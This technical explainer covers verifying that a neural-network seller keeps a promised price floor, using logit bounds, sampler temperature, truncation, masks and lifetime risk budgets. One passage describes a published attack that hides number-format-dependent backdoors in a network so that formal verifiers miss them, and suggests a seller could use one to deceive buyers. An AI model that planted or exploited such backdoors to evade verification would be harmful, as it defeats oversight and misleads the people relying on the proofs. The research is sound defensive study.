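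Wei and colleagues tested both cases on standard tasks. In one test, they bounded how bad the averaged prediction of five networks that classify handwritten digits could get if every pixel changed by about 3 in 256. The curved bounds lowered the limit on one error score from 0.442 to 0.420, but the calculation took about 92 seconds per image instead of 11. Wei and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to a general-purpose solver.

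For networks with attention layers, they used linear approximations to the curved bounds so that a CROWN-style verifier could handle them. On a medium-sized network at one setting, the verifier could prove that small changes would not alter the answer for 71.6% of digit images, up from 30%. On a transformer that judged film reviews, the improvement was never more than 2.2 percentage points. None of these experiments tried to prove that an output has a probability below one in a thousand, so they give only indirect evidence for pricing.

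### A misprint in a published formula

Bacci and Parker also use logit ranges to bound each action's probability separately. The upper bound for an action should use the upper limit of its own logit and the lower limits of the other actions' logits. But the preprint of their paper prints 1 minus the lower limit for each of the other actions.

A policy with two actions shows the problem. Suppose their logits are exactly 0 and −10. The first action's true probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10)), or about 0.99995. The printed formula replaces −10 with 1 − (−10) = 11 and gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^11), or about 0.000017. That is nearly 60,000 times smaller than the true probability, so it is not an upper bound. Using −10 instead of 11 gives the correct value, 0.99995.

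For the five-price seller, the printed formula limits the total probability of offering 60 or 70 to about 0.0000017. But that probability is 0.0000565 in the worked example, which is one situation inside the region. A seller who copied the formula would publish a limit that its own network exceeds by a factor of at least 34.

The error may be only in the text. "One minus" makes sense for probabilities, since with two actions the highest probability of one is 1 minus the lowest probability of the other, but it doesn't make sense for logits. A program that used the printed formula would also give both actions in the two-action example an upper bound of about 0.000017, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 1. Software that later combined those bounds would probably fail in an obvious way.

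The proof of the main theorem in the published version of Bacci and Parker's paper assumes that every action's probability lies between its two bounds. The misprint therefore doesn't affect the proof, but checking the proof wouldn't reveal it either. Anyone who builds on the method can quickly check that the upper bounds for all actions in a region add up to at least 1, and the lower bounds to at most 1. If either sum fails, at least one bound is wrong, though bounds that pass may still be wrong.

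### Splitting the region

Any of these bounds becomes tighter on a smaller region. The seller can cut the region into pieces, compute a bound for each piece, and use the largest as ε. This is sound because every situation belongs to some piece.

Splitting the stock range tightens the bound a lot for the stock-driven seller. With one piece, the bound from separate ranges is 0.000688. Two equal pieces lower it to 0.000253, four to 0.000154, and eight to 0.000120, approaching the true worst case of 0.0000932. The logits vary less within a narrow range of stock, so ignoring how they move together loosens the bound less.

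Choosing where to cut is harder with many inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs would produce over a million pieces. Bacci and Parker choose their cuts by sampling. They set a limit on the spread, which is the difference between an action's upper and lower probability in a piece, and run the network on random situations from that piece. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than the limit, the true spread must be at least as wide, so they cut the piece without running the slow solver. They compute proper bounds only if the sampled probabilities stay within the limit.

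To place a cut, the method takes the action whose sampled probabilities vary most and considers a fixed list of directions. For each direction, it looks for the position that best separates situations where the action is likely from those where it is unlikely. Each piece must have a minimum size, because cutting off a very small piece would be useless.

To prove a small ε, a seller only needs to cut pieces whose upper bound on the forbidden total is above the target. A piece in which the price moves unpredictably between 80 and 100 has a wide spread, but that is harmless if both forbidden prices stay rare. As with Li and colleagues' boxes, samples can guide the cuts without weakening the proof.

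### Loose bound or broken promise

When a bound comes out above the target, either the network breaks the promise somewhere or the method is too imprecise to show that it doesn't. Suppose the target for the stock-driven seller is ε = 0.0005 and using separate ranges gives a bound of 0.000688. We can't tell from that bound alone which explanation is right.

A search can look for a specific situation in which the network is too likely to make a forbidden offer. For each situation it tries, it runs the network once and reads the probability of a forbidden offer from the softmax output. It doesn't need to draw any offers, so it can detect even a risk of 1 in 17,700 from a single run.

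A common method is to follow the slope. The program starts at a random situation, works out which small changes to the inputs would raise the forbidden probability fastest, makes them, and moves back inside the region if it has stepped out. Wei and colleagues used such a search, known as a PGD attack, alongside their proved limits to find how bad their networks' scores could actually get. For the seller, it is better to climb ln A − ln B than the probability p itself, because a tiny p is nearly flat as a function of the logits and the program may find no slope to follow.

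If the search ends at round 3.7 or a bid of 61.37, the program has to move to a nearby real situation and check again. If a real situation has a forbidden probability above ε, the claim is false, and anyone with the network can confirm this by running it once on that situation. For the stock-driven seller, the search would reach a stock of 500 and a probability of 0.0000932, so the true worst case lies between 0.0000932 and 0.000688. Splitting the region in two brings the upper bound below 0.0005, which proves the claim for this seller.

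A failed search for a fault doesn't prove that there is none. The second seller described earlier has a network that offers 70 after a bid of 61.50 in round 7, and this fault is hard to find by following slopes because nearby situations may show no sign of it. But any sound upper bound for a region containing that situation must be close to 1. If the bounds on the harmless pieces are tight enough, halving the region about a dozen times isolates that one combination of round and bid out of 2,000, and one run of the network confirms the fault. The seller can then retrain the network, or hand that combination to a person and remove it from the region.

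Some pieces may remain undecided when the computing budget runs out. The seller can still publish the highest proved bound as ε, because it is sound. If the seller also publishes the highest probability the search found, the buyer can see how far ε might be above the true maximum.

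## How temperature, truncation and masks change the bound

The bound of 0.000688 holds only when the sampler runs at T = 1 with no truncation or masks. Temperature is the easiest setting to handle because the proved limits on the logits don't depend on it. The seller runs the slow verifier once and then divides those limits by the sampler's T.

At T = 2, the forbidden terms add up to e^(−3) + e^(−2) = 0.185 and the permitted ones to e^1 + e^1.5 + e^0.5 = 8.849. The bound is therefore 0.185 ÷ 9.034, or about 2.05%. The same calculation at T = 0.5 gives a bound of less than one in a million.

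| Temperature | Bound on forbidden offers | Margin needed for 1 in 1,000 | Chances of 80, 90 and 100 in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05% | 15.2 | 31%, 50%, 19% |
| 1 | 0.069% | 7.6 | 24%, 67%, 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.000073% | 3.8 | 12%, 87%, 2% |

The third column comes from the margin test, m ≥ T × ln(|F| ÷ ε), so the required margin is proportional to T. The five-price seller has a proved margin of 7, which is enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if T is at most about 0.92.

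The last column shows the drawback of lowering the temperature, which takes probability away from 80 and 100 as well as from the forbidden prices. At T = 0.5 the seller offers 90 in 87% of cases, so it has lost much of the unpredictability that justified a random policy.

### When cooling makes a violation more likely

Lowering the temperature makes the action with the highest logit more likely, even if the promise forbids it. Suppose the logit for 70 is 0.5 above the logit for 90, and all other prices have much lower logits. The seller offers 70 with probability 62% at T = 1 and 99% at T = 0.1. Raising the temperature to T = 2 only reduces the probability from 62% to 56%.

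Even when a permitted action has the top logit, the forbidden probability can rise before it falls as T decreases. Suppose one forbidden action has a logit of 0.9 and two permitted ones have logits of 1 and −10. At very high T, all three are about equally likely, so the forbidden probability is about 33%. It peaks at nearly 49% around T = 2.3, then falls to 48% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 0.1. It rises at first because the permitted action at −10 becomes less likely, and about half of its lost probability goes to the forbidden action. The gap of 0.1 between the top two logits matters only at much lower temperatures.

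A slight cooling reduces the forbidden probability exactly when the average permitted logit is higher than the average forbidden logit, with each logit weighted by its current probability. This is because the difference between the two averages is the rate at which ln A − ln B changes as 1/T rises. In the example, the forbidden average is always 0.9, while the permitted average is about −1.7 at T = 10 and almost 1 at T = 1.

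A bound proved at one temperature therefore doesn't generally hold at another. But if every permitted logit exceeds every forbidden logit throughout the region, the permitted average is always higher, and the bound also holds at every lower temperature. The five-price seller meets this condition, since its permitted logits never fall below 1 and its forbidden ones never rise above −4. The bound may still fail at higher temperatures, because as T grows, the forbidden probability of any network approaches the forbidden share of the price list, which is 40% here.

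If an operator can set T anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the claim has to cover that whole range, so T belongs in the input region with the round, the bid and the stock. This adds little computation to the margin test, because the condition z(s, 90) − z(s, 70) ≥ T × ln(|F| ÷ ε) is linear in T as well as in the logits, and a solver can treat T as one more unknown. A seller that lowers T as a negotiation goes on needs a separate ε for each temperature it uses.

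### Greedy choice

Softmax is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so samplers take the action with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy choice. The probability of a forbidden offer in each situation is then either 0 or 1. The seller's claim has the same form as the one Marzari and colleagues make about their robot, that no situation in the region gives a forbidden action the highest logit.

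If a verifier proves this, the seller can promise that the network will never make a forbidden offer. If a permitted and a forbidden logit tie, the outcome depends on the sampler's tie-breaking rule, so the seller should require a margin above zero.

A proof that the permitted action has the highest logit applies only to greedy choice. If the logits are 1 for the permitted action, 0.9 for the forbidden one and −10 for a third, the check succeeds, but sampling at T = 1 picks the forbidden action 48% of the time. Gross and Spieker mention an earlier verification tool that handles random policies by always taking the most probable action. A "safe" verdict from such a tool puts no useful limit on ε.

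### Cutting off the unlikely actions

Many samplers discard low-ranked actions before drawing one. Top-k truncation keeps the k actions with the highest logits. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen cut-off, such as 0.95. Both methods then set the probability of every discarded action to exactly zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

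For the five-price seller, top-k with k = 3 makes forbidden offers impossible, because 80, 90 and 100 always rank above 60 and 70. With k = 4, one forbidden price remains possible in every situation, and the bound falls only from 0.000688 to 0.000606. In general, top-k rules out forbidden actions only if at least k permitted actions outrank all of them in every situation.

With top-p, a small ε proved for the plain sampler can become an exact zero. Consider a forbidden action with probability at most ε. Every permitted action ranked below it is at most as likely, and all the forbidden actions together have probability at most ε. The actions ranked above it must therefore have a total probability of at least

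1 − (number of permitted actions + 1) × ε

For the five-price seller at T = 1, this is 1 − 4 × 0.000688, or about 0.997. If the sampler applies temperature first and then a cut-off of 0.95, the prices it keeps reach a total probability of 0.95 before it gets to 60 or 70.

When the proved ε is larger, truncation can change the outcome abruptly. Suppose a seller has only two actions, a permitted one with probability 95.1% and a forbidden one with probability 4.9%. A cut-off of 0.95 removes the forbidden action. If the gap between their logits shrinks by about 0.04, the probabilities become 94.9% and 5.1%, the sampler keeps both actions, and the chance of a violation jumps from 0 to 5.1%. A verifier has to find out which side of the cut-off each situation falls on.

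Truncation can also make a violation more likely. If two permitted actions have probabilities of 50% and 20% and a forbidden one has 30%, top-k with k = 2 removes the 20% action and raises the forbidden probability to 37.5%. A bound ε proved without truncation therefore has to be corrected. Top-p keeps actions whose total probability is at least the cut-off, so ε divided by the cut-off is a sound bound. For top-k, a sound bound is ε times the number of actions, divided by k.

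Like cooling, truncation also affects permitted offers. In the worked example, 90 and 80 together have a probability of 91%, so a cut-off of 0.9 would stop the seller from opening with 100 in that situation.

### Masks

A mask excludes the actions on a list, regardless of their scores. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines masking as a softmax in which each exponential is multiplied by 1 if the action is valid and by 0 if it isn't. A forbidden action then has a probability of zero for any logits. To prove that the network never chooses one, the seller needs only the list and the few lines of code that apply it, however large the network is.

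A mask would also fix the second seller, whose logit for 70 jumps to 30 after a bid of 61.50 in round 7. If the other logits do not change, the masked seller still offers 80, 90 and 100 with its usual probabilities.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats masks as one form of shield, a module that blocks or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. A shield can also reject an action after the draw, or replace it with a safe one. If the second seller redrew until it got a permitted price, the probabilities would be the same as with the mask, but round 7 would take around 130 billion draws on average. If the shield instead raised every low offer to the floor, the seller would offer 80 every time.

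With a mask, the bound depends on how the sampler applies it. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain that programmers usually replace the forbidden action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, instead of removing the action. Mathematically this leaves a tiny probability, but a computer rounds it to zero. But if the five-price seller changed the forbidden logits to only −20 and ran at T = 2, it would still offer each forbidden price about 3 times in a million.

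The replacement method also fails if every action is forbidden, because all the logits are then equal and softmax spreads the probability evenly over the actions. A seller needs some action that is always permitted, such as rejecting the bid.

An incomplete mask causes a failure that is harder to notice. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, each action had eight parts and the mask covered only two, so the agents could still choose invalid combinations. Similarly, a seller that masks the price field but not the rebate field can still choose an invalid combination of price and rebate.

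Some masks allow a small risk by design. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of each action in each state and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents learning to cross a grid without slipping into lava still had a few accidents. A mask that enforces a price floor doesn't need to calculate risk, because the forbidden prices are known in advance. Enforcing a promise such as "I will not end the month at a loss" would require that calculation, because the outcome also depends on later events.

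### Verifying a policy together with its filter

A mask determines which offers the seller can make, but it also changes the seller's other behavior, so a proof about the unmasked network may no longer apply. Suppose the second seller has a separate "accept" action with a logit of 5 in round 7. Without a mask, its chance of accepting the bid of 61.50 is about 1 in 70 billion, because it almost always offers 70. If a mask removes the offers of 60 and 70 but leaves "accept" available, that chance rises to 64%.

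*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) studies how masks affect safety checks for greedy policies in planning puzzles. The mask restricts the network's choice to the actions that are possible in the current state. Without it, a policy could choose an impossible move, which ended the run, so a policy could pass a safety check because it stalled before reaching a dangerous state. One network for a sliding-tile puzzle was safe without the mask and unsafe with it. Likewise, a negotiating program that keeps choosing invalid moves would never sell below its price floor, but only because it would never sell at all.

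The filter makes the proof harder because each action that wasn't chosen must either score lower than the chosen one or be impossible in that state, whereas without the filter it only has to score lower. These either-or conditions multiply the cases the solver has to consider. On one problem with four blocks to stack and a network with two layers of 64 units, a plain implementation took 29,202 seconds. Vinzent and Hoffmann's improved version took 214 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for the same network without the filter.

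Their networks were small, with at most 64 units in each of two hidden layers, and the improved method still left 9 of 27 cases undecided within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The seller doesn't need such a method to prove a price floor at a single decision, because the mask alone guarantees it. The method is needed to prove claims about where a sequence of masked decisions can lead.

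### What remains if someone removes the mask

The main objection to a mask is that the promise then depends on a few lines of code that the seller can delete. A network trained with a mask may make offers below the floor once the mask is removed.

Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simple strategy game by training agents to collect resources with a mask and then removing it. The agents' average reward was 40 on every map size with the mask, but fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest when it was removed. On the largest map without the mask, they tried to command a non-existent unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. They still performed much better than most agents trained with a penalty for invalid moves.

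A network trained with a mask doesn't learn the rule that the mask enforces, because the agent never takes a masked action. Huang and Ontañón show that the training signal for a masked action's logit is zero. Training therefore doesn't directly push that logit down, so it may not end up low.

Training without a mask and penalizing forbidden actions puts the rule into the weights, but Zabounidis and colleagues found that lowering an action's score where it is invalid also lowers it in situations the agent hasn't yet reached, because the same weights determine both scores. Under simplifying assumptions about the network, they prove that the action's probability in those situations shrinks exponentially. A seller that trains mostly on bids below 80 could learn not to accept anything, and then turn down the first bid of 85.

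They propose also training the network to predict which actions are valid. When they used these predictions in place of the true mask, the average score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. But the predictor is a neural network, so the seller would again have to prove limits on a network.

A seller can train and verify the network until it has a small ε without a mask, and then add one. For the five-price seller, the probability of a forbidden offer would be exactly zero while the mask works and at most 0.000688 if someone disables it. Anyone who can delete a mask can also raise the temperature or replace the weights, so the buyer still needs evidence about the whole running program.

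### Rounding errors in the proof and in the network

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result can depend on the format and on the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this difference in an attack. They added small detector units to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that it behaved normally in one number format and gave wrong answers in another. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. Other versions reacted to the order in which the computer added numbers.

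Every verifier tested missed the backdoor that depended on number format and the hardest of the backdoors that depended on the order of operations. Several of these tools already allow for their own rounding errors, but they still prove statements about the network in exact arithmetic, not the network as it runs. Ordinary rounding errors are usually far smaller than the errors this sabotage causes. But a seller might want to appear firm to one buyer while keeping the ability to sell to another for less, so a buyer can't assume that the network has no backdoor.

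Szász and colleagues conclude that a practically sound verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations, and reproduce its precision and rounding exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits.

Another option is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how existing tools did on 912 such checks. In the basic set-up, CBMC got 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

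If the seller has a proved limit on the total rounding error, it can include that limit in the bound. Suppose every logit in the running network is within 0.01 of its exact value. In the worst case, the forbidden logits are 0.01 too high and the permitted ones 0.01 too low, so the ratio A ÷ B grows by at most a factor of e^(0.02/T). At T = 1, the bound rises from 0.000688 to 0.000702. At T = 0.1, the factor would be 1.22, because a lower temperature magnifies the errors along with the logits. *TAO* (2025), which concerns checking whether someone ran a network correctly, similarly accepts differences within a tolerance set for each type of operation.

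### Different answers at temperature zero

Even with the same weights and T = 0, a network may not give the same answer every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large language model gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on one prompt at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (pieces of text), and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

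Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause of differing answers to the same prompt was the number of requests the server handled together (the batch size), rather than the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which people often blame. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the lab rewrote the calculations to use the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

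In a separate speed test, the improved version of this fix lengthened a run from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34.35% for its own software.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities themselves vary. They ran four models 50 times per prompt on four types of processor, mixing each prompt with others in batches of 2 to 16. For about 90% of the leading tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01%, but for about 1% the variation reached 5%. The largest changes affected tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues used only one processor at a time, so the probabilities could vary more in a service that spreads a model over several.

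The changes near zero are negligible in absolute terms, as the paper describes them, but the relative change matters more for a forbidden offer. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, and if a forbidden logit rises by 0.1, a very small probability grows by about 10% at T = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 at T = 0.1. Fifty runs also can't establish the largest possible change, so a sound bound still needs a proved error limit or a fixed order of operations.

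Fu and colleagues also note that temperature preserves the order of the actions, while numerical noise can change it. Under greedy choice or truncation, a change of order can matter a lot. For example, a forbidden action just below a top-p cut-off could move in and out of the set of actions that can be sampled as the server's load changes. The five-price seller is much safer, because noise would have to close a gap of 7 to put 70 ahead of 90.

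The random draw also needs checking. LMSYS's software lets each request carry its own seed, the number that determines the sequence of "random" draws, so an auditor can repeat a decision exactly even above temperature 0. But anyone who knows the seed and the logits can work out the offer in advance. A buyer who could choose the seed could keep trying seeds until the seller offered a forbidden price, which would take about 17,700 attempts in the worked example.

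Computers also draw from a limited set of random numbers. A common single-precision generator picks one of 2^24 evenly spaced values starting at 0, so no event can have a probability between 0 and about 1 in 17 million. Suppose the sampler goes through the price list from 60 upwards and stops when the running total of probabilities exceeds the random number. In the worked example at T = 0.5, the true probability of 60 is about 1 in 11 billion, but the sampler picks it whenever the random number is exactly 0, which happens about 670 times as often as it should. It never picks 70. The total probability is still below the bound of 0.000073% for that temperature, but a seller that promised "at most 1 in 100 million" based on its logits would be wrong.

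## How a small risk per decision grows over many decisions

The bound of 0.000688 covers one decision, but a seller that makes six offers in each of 500 negotiations makes 3,000 decisions. Judging whether the floor is likely to hold throughout requires a lifetime bound, δ, on the probability of at least one forbidden offer over all n decisions.

### From one decision to many

A decision's history is everything that happened before it, including all earlier bids, offers and sales. Suppose the seller has proved that, after every possible history, the next decision produces a forbidden offer with probability at most ε. Then the next decision avoids a forbidden offer with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever its history.

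The chain rule of probability writes the chance that all n decisions are clean as a product:

P(all clean) = P(1st clean) × P(2nd clean, given a clean 1st) × … × P(nth clean, given that all earlier ones were clean)

Each factor is an average, over the histories that could have occurred, of numbers that are all at least 1 − ε. The product is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n, which gives:

P(at least one forbidden offer) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε

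The simpler limit, nε, also follows from Boole's inequality (the union bound). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, 2026).

| Decisions | Chain-rule bound | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 69% |
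| 3,000 | 87% | above 100% |

A union bound above 100% doesn't limit the probability of at least one forbidden offer, but nε still limits the average number of forbidden offers, which is at most about 2.1 over 3,000 decisions.

The bound 1 − (1 − ε)^n doesn't require a seller's decisions to be independent, although textbooks usually introduce the formula for independent trials, such as rolls of a die. The seller's next offer depends on the buyer's bid, which depends on the seller's last offer, and the buyer may change tactics halfway through. All of this only affects which situation comes next, and ε bounds the risk in every situation in the input region. The bound therefore holds against a buyer who adapts, provided that no history can lead outside the region.

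The chain-rule formula also requires fresh random numbers for each decision. Suppose a sampler shuffles a list of 1,000 random numbers and uses each one once, and exactly one of them produces a forbidden offer. Each decision, taken alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden offer, yet one is certain to occur within 1,000 decisions. The chain-rule formula would give 63%, but it doesn't apply because after 999 decisions without a forbidden offer, the next is certain to produce one. The union bound still applies because it uses only the overall probability for each decision, and it correctly gives 100%. The random numbers also aren't fresh if a buyer knows the sampler's seed.

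### Why an average-case bound fails against a buyer who learns

The seller that always offers 70 after one particular bid in round 7 has an average risk of about 1 in 1,800. If its situations came up at random, the risk over 100 decisions would be at most 5.6%. But a buyer who tries a different bid in round 7 of each negotiation will find that bid within 200 negotiations, and can then buy at 70 every time.

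Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study an average-case version of the lifetime risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If query i has probability p_i of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one of n queries does so is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so probabilities too small to show up in a test can still add up. The paper's forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and its misuse experiments use attackers who don't adapt. The forecasts can be useful for ordinary traffic, but they don't limit what a buyer can get by searching for weak spots.

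### When the bound overstates the risk

The chain-rule bound assumes that every decision is as risky as the worst one. If each of the 1,000 decisions had the worked example's risk of 1 in 17,700, the lifetime risk would be 5.5%, not 50%.

The worst situation may also be impossible to repeat. The risk for the stock-driven seller is highest at 500 units. If each decision sold one unit, the stock would fall to 1 over 500 decisions and the lifetime risk would be about 2.9%, compared with 4.6% if every decision is treated as the worst one. But buyers can keep the stock at 500 by refusing to buy, so anyone claiming the lower figure needs a model of the negotiation.

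Some overstatement of the risk comes from the method of proof. A seller could try to reuse an old proof for a retrained network by showing that no action has become more than 1% likelier in any situation. *SPoRt* (2025) extends guarantees from one policy to another using the ratios of their action probabilities, and its bound on the new policy's failures multiplies these ratios over all the steps. A factor of 1.01 grows to 2.7 over 100 decisions and to about 21,000 over 1,000, and *SPoRt* describes the result as very conservative for long runs. The five-price seller can avoid this growth by raising ε by 1% and then using the chain rule.

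### When the growth is real

The proved logit limits also give a minimum risk per decision. The forbidden logits never fall below −9 and −7, and the permitted ones never rise above 4, 5 and 3, so at T = 1 the probability of a forbidden offer is at least 0.0000046, or about 1 in 215,000, in every situation in the region. By the chain rule, the seller's lifetime risk is at least 50% after about 150,000 decisions and at least 99% after a million, whatever the buyers do.

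If this seller keeps making decisions at a fixed temperature, it will eventually break its promise with probability 1. A single situation is enough to cause this if a buyer can keep returning the seller to it. If a forbidden offer has probability p in that situation, the risk after n visits is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is the limit, as t grows, of the probability of reaching it within t steps.

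### Splitting a lifetime budget

If a seller will make at most n decisions, limiting the risk of each one to ε = δ/n keeps the lifetime risk to at most δ, by the union bound. For a lifetime risk of 0.1% over 1,000 decisions, the risk per decision can be at most one in a million, which requires a margin of 14.5 at T = 1. The five-price seller's proved margin is only 7, so it would have to lower T to about 0.48.

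The same calculation shows how many decisions a given ε allows. A lifetime limit of 1% allows 14 decisions at T = 1, where the bound is 0.000688 per decision, and more than 13,000 at T = 0.5.

The required margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so lowering ε from one in a million to one in a billion adds 6.9 to it at T = 1, for a total of 21.4. The seller can therefore make a thousand times as many decisions at the same overall risk by adding a fixed amount to the margin.

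The shares need not be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces risk allocation to Ono and Williams in 2008 and compares it to dividing a limited resource. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026), which concerns steering systems under random disturbances, uses equal shares for part of its risk budget. It describes them as more cautious than optimized shares, but they keep the calculation simpler.

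A pricing seller can gain only so much by dividing its risk budget unequally among decisions, because the temperature permitted for each decision depends on the logarithm of its share. Suppose the seller allows a 0.1% risk per negotiation, makes six decisions in each, and has a margin of 7. Equal shares permit a temperature of 0.75 for all six decisions. Giving half the budget to the opening offer, where unpredictability may matter most, raises the permitted temperature to 0.84 for that offer and lowers it to 0.71 for the other five decisions.

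Similar theorems exist for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, study a filter that replaces risky actions with those of a backup policy. They prove that if the risk limits for each step add up to at most a chosen total, the agent's lifetime risk stays within that total, whatever policy proposes the actions. The result requires the backup policy to be safe enough from every starting state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the union bound to prove a similar result for a fixed number of steps.

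### Cooling when there is no end date

Without a known n, the seller needs an endless list of shares with a finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli give one example, based on the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. In the seller's notation, decision number t gets:

ε_t = 6δ ÷ (π² × t²)

The shares add up to exactly δ over an unlimited number of decisions. A seller can keep to them by lowering the temperature. The margin test says that the probability of a forbidden offer is below |F| × e^(−m/T), so it is enough that:

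- |F| × e^(−m/T_t) ≤ 6δ ÷ (π² × t²)
- T_t ≤ m ÷ ln(|F| × π² × t² ÷ (6δ))

With m = 7, two forbidden prices and δ = 0.001, the rule gives:

| Decision | Share of the risk budget | Highest temperature | Chance of offering 90 in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.86 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.55 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.00000006 | 0.40 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000006 | 0.32 | 96% |

The seller slowly becomes more predictable as it makes more decisions. If the number of decisions were fixed at 1,000 in advance, the seller could use a temperature of 0.48 throughout. The cooling rule sets a higher temperature than that for the first 24 decisions and a lower one afterwards. Risk shares that shrink only in proportion to 1/t would allow higher temperatures, but their sum grows without limit, so they don't give a lifetime bound.

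The sampler can undermine this rule. With single-precision random numbers, it can pick 60 about once in 17 million draws, no matter how low the temperature is. From about the hundredth decision, that risk alone exceeds the decision's share. Because this risk doesn't shrink with later decisions, the lifetime risk again approaches 1. A double-precision generator with 2^53 possible values delays the problem until about decision 2.3 million.

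### Keeping a running account

Giving each decision a fixed share of the allowed risk δ is wasteful, because most situations are less risky than the proved worst case. The seller's program can compute the actual risk before each draw by adding up the softmax probabilities of the forbidden offers. It can keep a running total of this risk over the draws it makes, and refuse any draw that would push the total above δ. The probability of at least one forbidden offer is no greater than the average number of them, which equals the average of the final total, and that total never exceeds δ.

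With δ = 1%, the fixed limit of 0.000688 allows 14 decisions. If every situation resembled the worked example, the budget would last for 176 decisions. The seller also needs a risk-free action for when the budget runs out, such as rejecting the bid. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, designed a budget of this kind for self-driving vehicles and demonstrated it on a heavy truck. Their fallback is an emergency stop, and they reserve enough of the budget to cover its risk.

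They also describe how a program that plans ahead can exceed its risk limit. Suppose a seller may take a total risk of 0.1% over 600 decisions. It plans six decisions at a time, and each plan may use six decisions' share of the risk, or 0.001%. The seller carries out only the first step, then makes a new plan with another 0.001%. If every plan puts all its risk on the first step, the seller takes a 0.001% risk at each decision and 0.6% in total, six times its limit. The seller can prevent this by subtracting the risk it actually takes at each step from what remains of the 0.1%.

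The opposite mistake is to subtract too much from the risk budget. Goodall and Belardinelli's filter measures an action's risk as the probability that a failure ever follows. Subtracting that whole probability at every step would count the same future risk repeatedly, so they subtract only the immediate risk and adjust the remaining budget because no failure has happened yet. The seller's account doesn't have this problem, because a forbidden offer breaks the promise at once.

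A filter without such an account can fail even if every action looks acceptable on its own. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines filters that block an action only if it raises the risk too much compared with the safest choice. In one example, two actions each pass this test, but an agent that takes both exceeds the overall risk limit of 10%. The later action is acceptable only if the agent avoided the earlier one.

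They also prove that any filter that guarantees the limit must change some policies that already meet it. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends an agent to one of two places, each with an action that always ends in failure. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one place is within the limit. But the filter's decision depends only on the place the agent has reached, so to leave all such agents alone, it would have to allow the fatal action in both places. An agent that takes it in both would then fail every time. The seller's account is also stricter than necessary, because it keeps the total within δ on every possible course of events, while the promise limits only the average over them.

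### Choosing the unit when many copies negotiate

If the risk per decision is at most 0.000688, the risk for one buyer in a negotiation with six decisions is at most 0.41%. But a supplier may worry that a forbidden price will leak out and weaken its position with other buyers. That supplier cares about the risk across all 500 negotiations, which is at most 87%. Huang and colleagues write their limit as a fixed amount plus an amount per step, so a designer can promise a maximum risk for a task or for every million steps.

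In aviation, a safety target for a whole aircraft can be divided among its possible failures. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on US guidance for aircraft systems, an "extremely improbable" failure is one not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type, which corresponds to a probability of one in a billion or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how that figure can follow from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is one occurrence per billion hours.

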